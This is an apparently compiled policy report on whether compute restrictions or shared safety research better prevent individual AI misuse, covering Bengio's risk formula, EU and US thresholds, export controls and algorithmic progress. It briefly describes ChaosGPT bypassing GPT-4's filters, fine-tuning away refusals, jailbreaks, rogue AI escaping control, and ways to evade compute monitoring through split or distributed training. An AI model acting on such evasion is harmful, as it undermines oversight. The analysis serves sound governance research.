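# Preventing AI misuse by individuals: restricting compute or sharing safety research

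## Who could misuse AI, and how they could get it

Individual misuse of AI means one person or a small group, without the backing of a state or large company, using an AI system to cause serious harm. Researchers worry most about biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and deliberately released autonomous programs. Two policies aim to prevent this. One restricts compute, the processing power needed to train powerful models, so that few people can make one. The other shares AI safety research freely, so that developers can build AI systems well and defenders know what to prepare for.

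In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wrote that people who knew how to build safe superintelligent AI would still have no clear way to stop others from building a dangerous version. This problem puts restricting compute and sharing safety research in conflict. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, noted how rarely anyone discussed the problem.

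### Bengio's argument

Bengio assumes that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a computer. He also assumes that a computer with human learning ability would overtake people, since it could copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. If both assumptions hold, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own. Bengio calls such a system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, and he thinks it could unless its goals strictly include human well-being. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they do, so by this argument someone could build a rogue AI as soon as researchers find the principles of superintelligence.

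Whether someone builds a rogue AI depends on motive as well as ability. Rage, hatred and psychosis already drive some people to violence. These people rarely cause catastrophes, because they are uncommon and individuals lack the means. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give individuals the means, provided that many people could get the code and hardware. One or a few people with the will to use it would then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

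The last premise concerns safety knowledge. Suppose researchers learn to build an "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. Someone can still write a short program that keeps asking the oracle how to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that the open-source project Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT. It concludes that a recipe for safe AI is "not sufficient" and that society also has to keep people from ignoring it. The forum post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* adds that the first systems developers learn to control will probably follow their owners' orders, which would make them more useful to a bad owner than systems that disobey.

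In the FAQ, Bengio turns the argument into four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years, without new regulation, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. B is the chance that, given A, someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal. C is the chance that, given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, which is roughly the careless case. D is the chance that existing defences hold anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then about

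A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

With invented values of A = 0.5, B = 0.2, C = 0.4 and D = 0.5, the risk is 13%. If published safety research stopped every careless builder, C would drop to zero and the risk to 5%. Making builders more careful could not lower it further, because the people behind B already mean harm. But research can also strengthen defences, and raising D from 0.5 to 0.8 would also cut the original 13% to about 5%. Restricting compute lowers A by keeping the cost high, and lowers B and C by reducing the number of people who get the chance.

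Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. This seems right only where the risk is already small. If ten million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, an attempt is practically certain. With ten thousand people the chance is about 1%, so cutting access a thousandfold reduces the probability only about a hundredfold. The reduction would be smaller still if the people who get past the restriction are the determined ones, as one would expect. Statement A also uses a midsize company's budget as its threshold. The argument would apply to individuals only if costs fell further or there were a way to skip the training altogether.

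Critics can also question how many people would try. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, treats this as the best objection to his own fears about biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explains that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated because somebody with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose. AI could give a disturbed loner the virologist's ability, but the loner may still lack the patience for a process that takes months, or may want a more theatrical kind of violence. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since the motive only has to appear once. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows that small groups with such a motive exist. Nobody knows how often they would turn to AI.

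The D in the formula stands for defence, the other weak point. A rogue AI still has to get past everyone else, including people with safe AI systems. Bengio accepts that a large and varied set of safe systems would help, but doubts that it would be enough if one group suddenly jumped ahead of the rest. In the discussion under *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a commenter grants that attackers have a large advantage in biotechnology but questions whether they have one anywhere else. If they don't, the danger from one determined person depends heavily on the weapon.

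### Two meanings of "rogue"

"Rogue" can describe a person who acts outside institutions or an AI system that acts outside human control, and either can occur without the other. A poisoner who gets instructions from a chatbot is a rogue person using an AI that is still under human control. If a company's AI agent escapes, the AI is rogue even though nobody at the company is. Bengio's 2023 essay is about rogue AI, and it presents the "genocidal human" as the fastest way for such a system to arise.

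Bengio's later writing separates misuse from loss of control more clearly. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) distinguishes the deliberate use of AI as a destructive tool from loss of control, which can itself be deliberate or accidental. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" and loss of control to rogue AIs as different categories of catastrophe. This matters for policy because making AI systems obey their users reduces the risk of loss of control but not the risk of misuse. From here on, "rogue AI" refers only to an AI system, not to a person misusing one.

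### What it takes to make a model and to run one

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a fairly short program combines with the user's input to produce an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and adapt.

Training sets a model's weights. The training program feeds the model text as tokens (short words or parts of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Running the trained model is called inference and does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Companies use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals.

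Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications. For the usual kind of language model a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

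At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes about 50,000 chip-hours and costs about $100,000. This is a reasonable reference budget for a determined individual because it is a lot of money, but some people could raise it. The estimate excludes failed runs, data and wages.

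Running a model uses only the prediction step, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Generating a million tokens with the same model takes 2×10^16 FLOP, one three-millionth of the compute used to train it. A law that applies above some amount of training compute therefore does not cover someone who only runs a model.

### Three kinds of people

A malicious user takes an existing model and uses it to do harm. ChaosGPT, whose creator used OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than training a model, is an early example in form, though the creator seems to have meant it as a joke. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the project appeared a month after GPT-4 was released, bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but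 it could not plan far ahead or break into computers, and nothing came of it.

A malicious developer trains or alters a model to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers who meant no harm took a system for designing medicines, which penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward them. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make and deliver the substance, but the change was small and a hostile chemist could have made it.

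A careless developer builds or releases something dangerous without meaning harm. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes a biological AI model hoping to speed up medical progress, even though others could use it to design pathogens. An unaffiliated programmer could make the same mistake with nobody to check the decision. If many people hold similar models, the least cautious of them can make the technology public by releasing one, and nobody can undo the release.

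The only obvious audience for safety research is careless developers, who would presumably follow good advice if they heard it. Malicious people can ignore the advice or use it to learn what the defences are.

### Four routes to a dangerous system

An individual could train a model from scratch, as Bengio's public recipe suggests. Compute restrictions target this route most directly. Training takes chips, data and engineering skill, and the reference budget limits how far an individual can go.

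Altering an open-weight model avoids nearly all of that expense, because someone else has already paid for the training. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, describes two ways to remove the protections: delete the code that contains the safety conditions, or fine-tune the model until the safety training no longer works. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. What someone can do with an altered model then depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

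A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet, which Amodei describes as "renting" expertise. Customers need no special hardware, but the owner can filter their requests and close their accounts. An attacker therefore needs a jailbreak, meaning a prompt or other trick that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

An outsider could steal a closed model by breaking into the company's network, or an employee could copy the file. The thief would get a closed model's capabilities and could run and fine-tune the model as freely as an open one, without the company monitoring its use. A lone individual would find it hard to steal a model, but much easier to use a copy that someone else has leaked.

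| | Trains from scratch | Alters an open-weight model | Uses a hosted model | Steals weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | No | Runs a version that someone else altered | Main route, if a jailbreak works | Unlikely alone; may run a leaked copy |
| Malicious developer | Possible within a small budget | Cheapest way to remove refusals | Only where the company sells fine-tuning, and under its eye | Large gain, hard to do |
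| Careless developer | Possible within a small budget | Likely route; may publish the result | Builds an agent with too much freedom | No |

Only the first column requires a large training run.

### Open research, open code and open weights

Arguments about "openness" in AI often mix up three things that a developer can publish separately. Open safety research consists of findings and methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests, testing it for dangerous abilities, and detecting misuse. Open code is software, and if it includes the training code, it comes close to full instructions for making the model. Open weights are the trained model itself. A company can publish its safety methods while keeping its weights secret, or release its weights without explaining how it tested them.

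Bengio says that his own research group relies on open-weight models, so closing them would slow some safety work. In the FAQ, he still calls for withholding the code and weights of large general-purpose systems that people could weaponise. He also calls for much more investment in AI safety, but he does not want all safety research shared. In the *Journal of Democracy* essay, he wants methods of defence against rogue AIs kept confidential, because attackers could study them.

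### What "depends on" can mean

The claim that preventing misuse depends on a policy can mean three things. The policy could be necessary, so that prevention fails without it whatever else governments and companies do. It could be sufficient, so that prevention succeeds with it alone. Or it could be the most effective policy at the margin, so that the next million dollars or the next law would avert more harm there than elsewhere.

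Bengio's argument that safety knowledge is not sufficient is hard to fault. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* makes a similar point about governments and companies: even if someone knew how to control a superintelligence, the institutions to stop people from abusing it would be missing. Neither point shows that safety knowledge is unnecessary or settles whether restricting compute would do better. Restricting compute would be sufficient only if training were the only way to get a dangerous system, and necessary only if every other barrier were bound to fail, including safeguards on hosted models and the difficulty of obtaining a pathogen.

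The marginal reading is the most useful one for a government with limited money and attention, but also the hardest to settle. A policy can be the best next step even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Judging whether it is the best next step requires knowing which of the three kinds of people is most likely to cause the harm, which route they would take, and how fast the cost of that route is falling.

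## How restricting training compute works

Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Governments that want to influence who trains powerful models have focused on the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons for this focus: outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, owners can deny others access to it, officials can measure it, and only a few companies make the hardware.

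### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Large training runs are hard to hide because they use thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. They acknowledge that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector can't tell what a data centre's chips are computing just by finding it.

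Chips are also easy to withhold. A person has to own or rent a chip to use it, and the owner can always cut off a renter. A chip that is busy with one person's calculations can't do anyone else's. But anyone who has downloaded data or a paper describing an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Published model weights and safety research are hard to restrict for the same reason.

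A law can also specify an amount of compute, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent, and civil liberties rightly limit government control over where researchers work. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. A government with influence over these three companies can affect almost everyone's supply.

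### What $100,000 buys

How much restricting training compute affects individuals depends on how much compute they can afford. At $2.50 an hour, the reference budget of $100,000 buys 40,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip usually used as the unit. With each chip running at 40% of its theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second, that provides about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Halving the rent would double the total to about 1.2 × 10^23. At $2.50 an hour, the budget is about 17 times too small for a run of 10^24 FLOP, 170 times too small for 10^25 and 1,700 times too small for 10^26.

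An individual could use the whole budget by running 16 H100s for 104 days. Those chips fit in two servers and draw at most about 20 kilowatts, a five-thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, so satellites wouldn't detect them. The company renting out the chips could still refuse the customer, but it would need a reason to investigate them. Most of the properties that make compute easy to govern apply to large quantities, which a determined individual doesn't buy.

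### Thresholds that trigger duties

A developer whose training run passes a compute threshold has to do certain things, such as test the model or report to a regulator, and may then continue. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe the threshold as a filter. Training compute roughly tracks what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. One advantage they list is that a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, so on this view it is meant to leave individuals out.

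The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold now in force. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in the same class because of its capabilities, and it can change the threshold. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the provider of such a model must assess its risks, test it by attacking it, secure it and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

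The 10^25 threshold has quickly become outdated. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four systems above it in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

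The EU also has a lower threshold that some individuals could reach. According to Digital Magazin, a model with general uses counts as a general-purpose model from 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $170,000 at the rate above. The duties at this level are light. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties apply only to people who put a model on the EU market, so they don't cover a malicious developer who trains a model and keeps it private.

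In the United States, state laws set the compute thresholds in force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both laws regulate frontier developers, so an individual would not notice their effects.

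President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes and proteins, because specialised models can be dangerous even when they are small. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The lower threshold for biological models had gaps even while it was in force. Pistillo and colleagues cite a finding that a model could train on every known protein sequence and still avoid that threshold, so long as most of its data came from elsewhere. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train. They conclude that compute rules are a poor fit for small specialised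 models, because a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous ones would also catch many harmless ones.

Counting operations can also understate what a general model can do. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools, can raise performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained on the reference budget of 6 × 10^22 operations would perform like one trained on nearly 2 × 10^24, but its official count would not change.

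All these laws also rely on developers to report their own compute honestly. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check these figures. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build one in November 2026. Self-reporting may be tolerable for large companies, which have a lot to lose and employees who can blow the whistle, but it would be useless against a malicious developer.

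### Caps that deny access

A compute cap makes it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, however careful the developer is. No major jurisdiction has one. In 2023, campaigners proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, when the best models had already been trained with more than that.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. Owners would also have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

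These limits support one another, because someone who stayed below the registration threshold could break the training cap only very slowly. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach that cap of 10^24 FLOP, and about six months to reach the fine-tuning cap of 10^23 FLOP.

The reference budget, a 104-day run on 16 chips, is within all three limits. It needs no registration, is far below the training cap, and would be legal even as fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than this run.

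| Training compute | Times the reference budget | Cost at the same rate | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 | $170,000 | EU line for general-purpose models; revoked US line for biological models; MIRI's fine-tuning cap |
| 10^24 FLOP | 17 | $1.7 million | MIRI's training cap |
| 10^25 FLOP | 170 | $17 million | EU line for systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,700 | $170 million | California; New York; revoked US order 14110 |

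Individuals already can't afford frontier training, and the compute thresholds now in law apply to companies. In Bengio's formula, these thresholds barely change A, the chance that people will be able to build a superhuman system at a modest cost, though they may improve the defences behind D. A cap on training compute could lower A by stopping companies from training stronger models that individuals might later download, jailbreak or steal.

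Restricting training compute would do less about models that already exist. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, about 21 times MIRI's cap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took more compute than GPT-4. Better algorithms and training spread over many small clusters could also weaken the price barrier over time.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

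Most people who train models rent the chips, so the companies that rent them out are an obvious place to check. Under a know-your-customer rule, similar to the rules for banks, a provider must establish who a customer is, who owns the customer's company and what the computing is for. Executive Order 14110 called for US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also called for reporting on clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

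Ansari describes a proposal for compute providers to track customers' use without reading their data or code. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Providers already keep the necessary records for billing, but a customer can avoid the warning by splitting the job among several providers. Researchers have also built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

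An individual with the reference budget might have to show identification but would almost certainly not trigger the warning. If a provider set the warning at 1% of a 10^26 threshold, a customer would have to spend about $1.7 million to trigger it. A provider could set it much lower, but would then be checking many ordinary customers.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. The controls covered shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule intended to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get round the restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

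The duty falls first on the chip supplier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, and if a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a red flag.

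The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. The rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), ending it also removed a control on exporting model weights, which would have restricted finished models rather than the means of making them.

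Export controls are not aimed at individuals. A private person in an embargoed country might find it harder to rent chips if data centre operators became cautious. But renting 750 H100s costs nearly $1,900 an hour, so the reference budget would run out in a little over two days anyway. Export controls may still affect individuals indirectly if they slow the foreign companies that release open-weight models.

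### Registering and tracking chips

Export controls work only if chips stay where they are licensed to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version allows several methods, including on-site inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", since owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips.

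Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia didn't comment, but its later actions support him. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that the company would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to install software that can track its processors. She also reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. That act was not yet law, though Congress has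 passed one every year for half a century.

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. Engineers would have to build a meter into the chip to track that. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its own operations, but its makers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. He cites one estimate that the leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

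The Chip Security Act covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not affect someone who bought 16 chips to use in the United States. MIRI's registration rule would also apply to chips used domestically, but only to someone with at least 17.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring compute involves collecting information about how people use computers. Heim and colleagues, who favour compute governance, accept that this makes leaks of personal and commercial data more likely. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the verifying and why anyone should trust them. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to unlock it before the dispute reached a hearing, so no court settled whether the government could force a company to cooperate.

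Proposals usually respond to concerns about monitoring by collecting very little information. Bernabei and colleagues would let a chip record whether a training run passes the threshold, and perhaps snapshots of the weights, but never the training data. Heim and colleagues would check only direct buyers of large amounts of compute and exempt small-scale computing.

That seems a good answer for consumers, but it exempts the individuals this report is about, because the reference budget is small by industry standards. To catch a malicious developer who spends $100,000, providers would have to vet every customer who spends that much, most of whom are presumably start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses. It's hard to see how a government could do much to protect small buyers' privacy while also using their compute purchases to find dangerous individuals among them.

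Restricting compute could concentrate power in regulators and the largest companies. Whoever decides who gets compute controls an important economic resource, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies could capture the regulator or that an authoritarian government could use the controls to entrench itself. They suggest public consultation, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and legal limits on what regulators may demand. Several of the 19 people who wrote the underlying report worked at OpenAI, which might gain from rules that burden its competitors, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this "healthy". The concern is much stronger for caps than for reporting thresholds, because a cap with exceptions lets whoever grants them decide which developers can train larger models, a decision that a reporting duty leaves to the developers.

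Legal authority is a more practical problem, at least in the United States. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months because a new president could revoke it without Congress. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but a fixed compute threshold in a statute goes out of date. Congress could let an agency update the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues advise Congress to grant that power clearly, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

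State laws face a different threat: Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress may settle the conflict over these laws. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the draft FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective. A separate bill passed by the House would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to chips, which the November rule covers only through the supply of the hardware.

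A cap like MIRI's would also need other countries to agree. France's AI Commission complained that even order 14110, which only required reporting, would strengthen American dominance by slowing foreign developers. Bernabei and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for a body to oversee such an agreement, was created 11 years after the first American proposal in 1946. Until enough countries joined, anyone who wanted to train above the cap could rent chips in a country that hadn't.

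## How long the compute barrier lasts

Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the reference budget of $100,000 can buy. Policies that restrict training compute depend on dangerous models also staying out of an individual's reach. Those models could come within reach if better methods lower the compute a capability needs, or if people learn to combine scattered chips over the internet. Some dangerous models may also be small to begin with.

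### Years until a capability fits the budget

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this figure by r every year. After t years it takes C/r^t. An individual who can afford B operations can train the model once C/r^t has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For C, take 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line for systemic risk, and for B the reference budget of 6 × 10^22. C is then about 167 times B. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the individual has to wait 4.7 years. If it falls sixtyfold, the wait is 15 months.

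| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^25 FLOP to the reference budget | Years from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 6× | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 10× | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 16× | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 60× | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Starting from a much larger model adds little time. A tenfold increase in C adds 2.1 years at 3× per year and less than seven months at 60× per year. Someone with $1 million instead of $100,000 would save the same amount of time.

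The table holds chip prices constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. Including this improvement cuts the wait at 3× from 4.7 years to 3.8, but makes almost no difference at 60×.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out any gains from post-training, the later stage in which models learn to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason at length before answering.

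*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is closer to what matters for individuals. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, or standard tests. For each score level, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and calculated how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60×.

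Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by the research group Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Distillation is only possible after someone has trained the larger model.

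Scher's method is noisy. It gave a rate of about 2× a year at one score level and about 30,000× at another. Ho and colleagues (2025) had used nearly the same method to check their main results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and they considered the method unreliable. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same complaint about Scher's results. He added that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they run, which isn't included in training compute.

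Even so, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catching up, and his forecast was close to Scher's. Both started from a DeepSeek model released in September 2025, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected somebody to match its score within a year using 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23. The low end of Shah's 80% range was 6 × 10^22, which is the reference budget.

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1× to 300×, according to the Epoch AI post. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. For a model first trained with 10^25 FLOP, an individual would wait 7.4 years at 2× or 1.3 years at 50×. The estimates vary too much to plan around a single number, but most of these rates would give an individual access within a few years of the first developer.

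For older models, that time may already have passed. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index that Scher used, and the compute needed to score at least 20 fell by 8.6× a year between March 2023 and July 2025. If the same rate continued, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the reference budget by about the end of 2025. A determined individual could then train a model that does about as well as GPT-4 on these tests. ChaosGPT ran on GPT-4 and achieved nothing, which makes this less alarming. The formula gives the wait for a chosen amount of compute, but nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

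### Gains that depend on scale

Individuals may also benefit less from better methods than large companies do. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where those gains came from. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 10×, or by less than 100× when others from the literature were included.

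They attribute this to a few methods that help more as compute grows. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Epoch AI post reports that in their experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A company that increases its compute every year therefore keeps getting more out of the transformer without inventing anything, while an individual whose budget stays the same gets the benefit only once.

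This is only limited reassurance, because the "small" models in these experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP. The reference budget is 60,000 times larger, so an individual would already get much of the benefit of scale. The Epoch AI post calculates from the same results that algorithms improved by about 2.2× a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would make the wait from 10^25 FLOP about 6.4 years. That calculation extrapolates the experimental results across five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out distillation and better training data, which the post suggests may account for most of the recent gains and which can help people with small budgets.

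### Training over ordinary internet links

Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs. Separate research changes where the chips can be, which could make a large training run much harder for a regulator to find.

Developers usually speed up training by running many copies of a model at once on different parts of the data. After every step, the copies exchange their updates and average them so they stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one update is about 20 gigabytes. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 27 minutes to send it, which is far too slow if the chips have to wait after each step. Data centres solve this with links thousands of times faster.

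A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, avoids most of the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the changes to its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and continue training. Compressing the changes by a factor of about 150, as one recent project did, would cut the 27 minutes to about 11 seconds. Sites can also keep training while the data travels. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the sites training the INTELLECT-1 model exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

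Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places, which could help a developer hide from regulators. In decentralised training, volunteers or small companies contribute their own chips and no central body needs to be in charge. This could give people access to more chips than they could buy.

An evader could try to limit every site to 16 H100s, a size that MIRI's draft agreement would not require anyone to register. Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, modelled the cost of this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assuming home-grade internet connections and a regulator who is actively looking.

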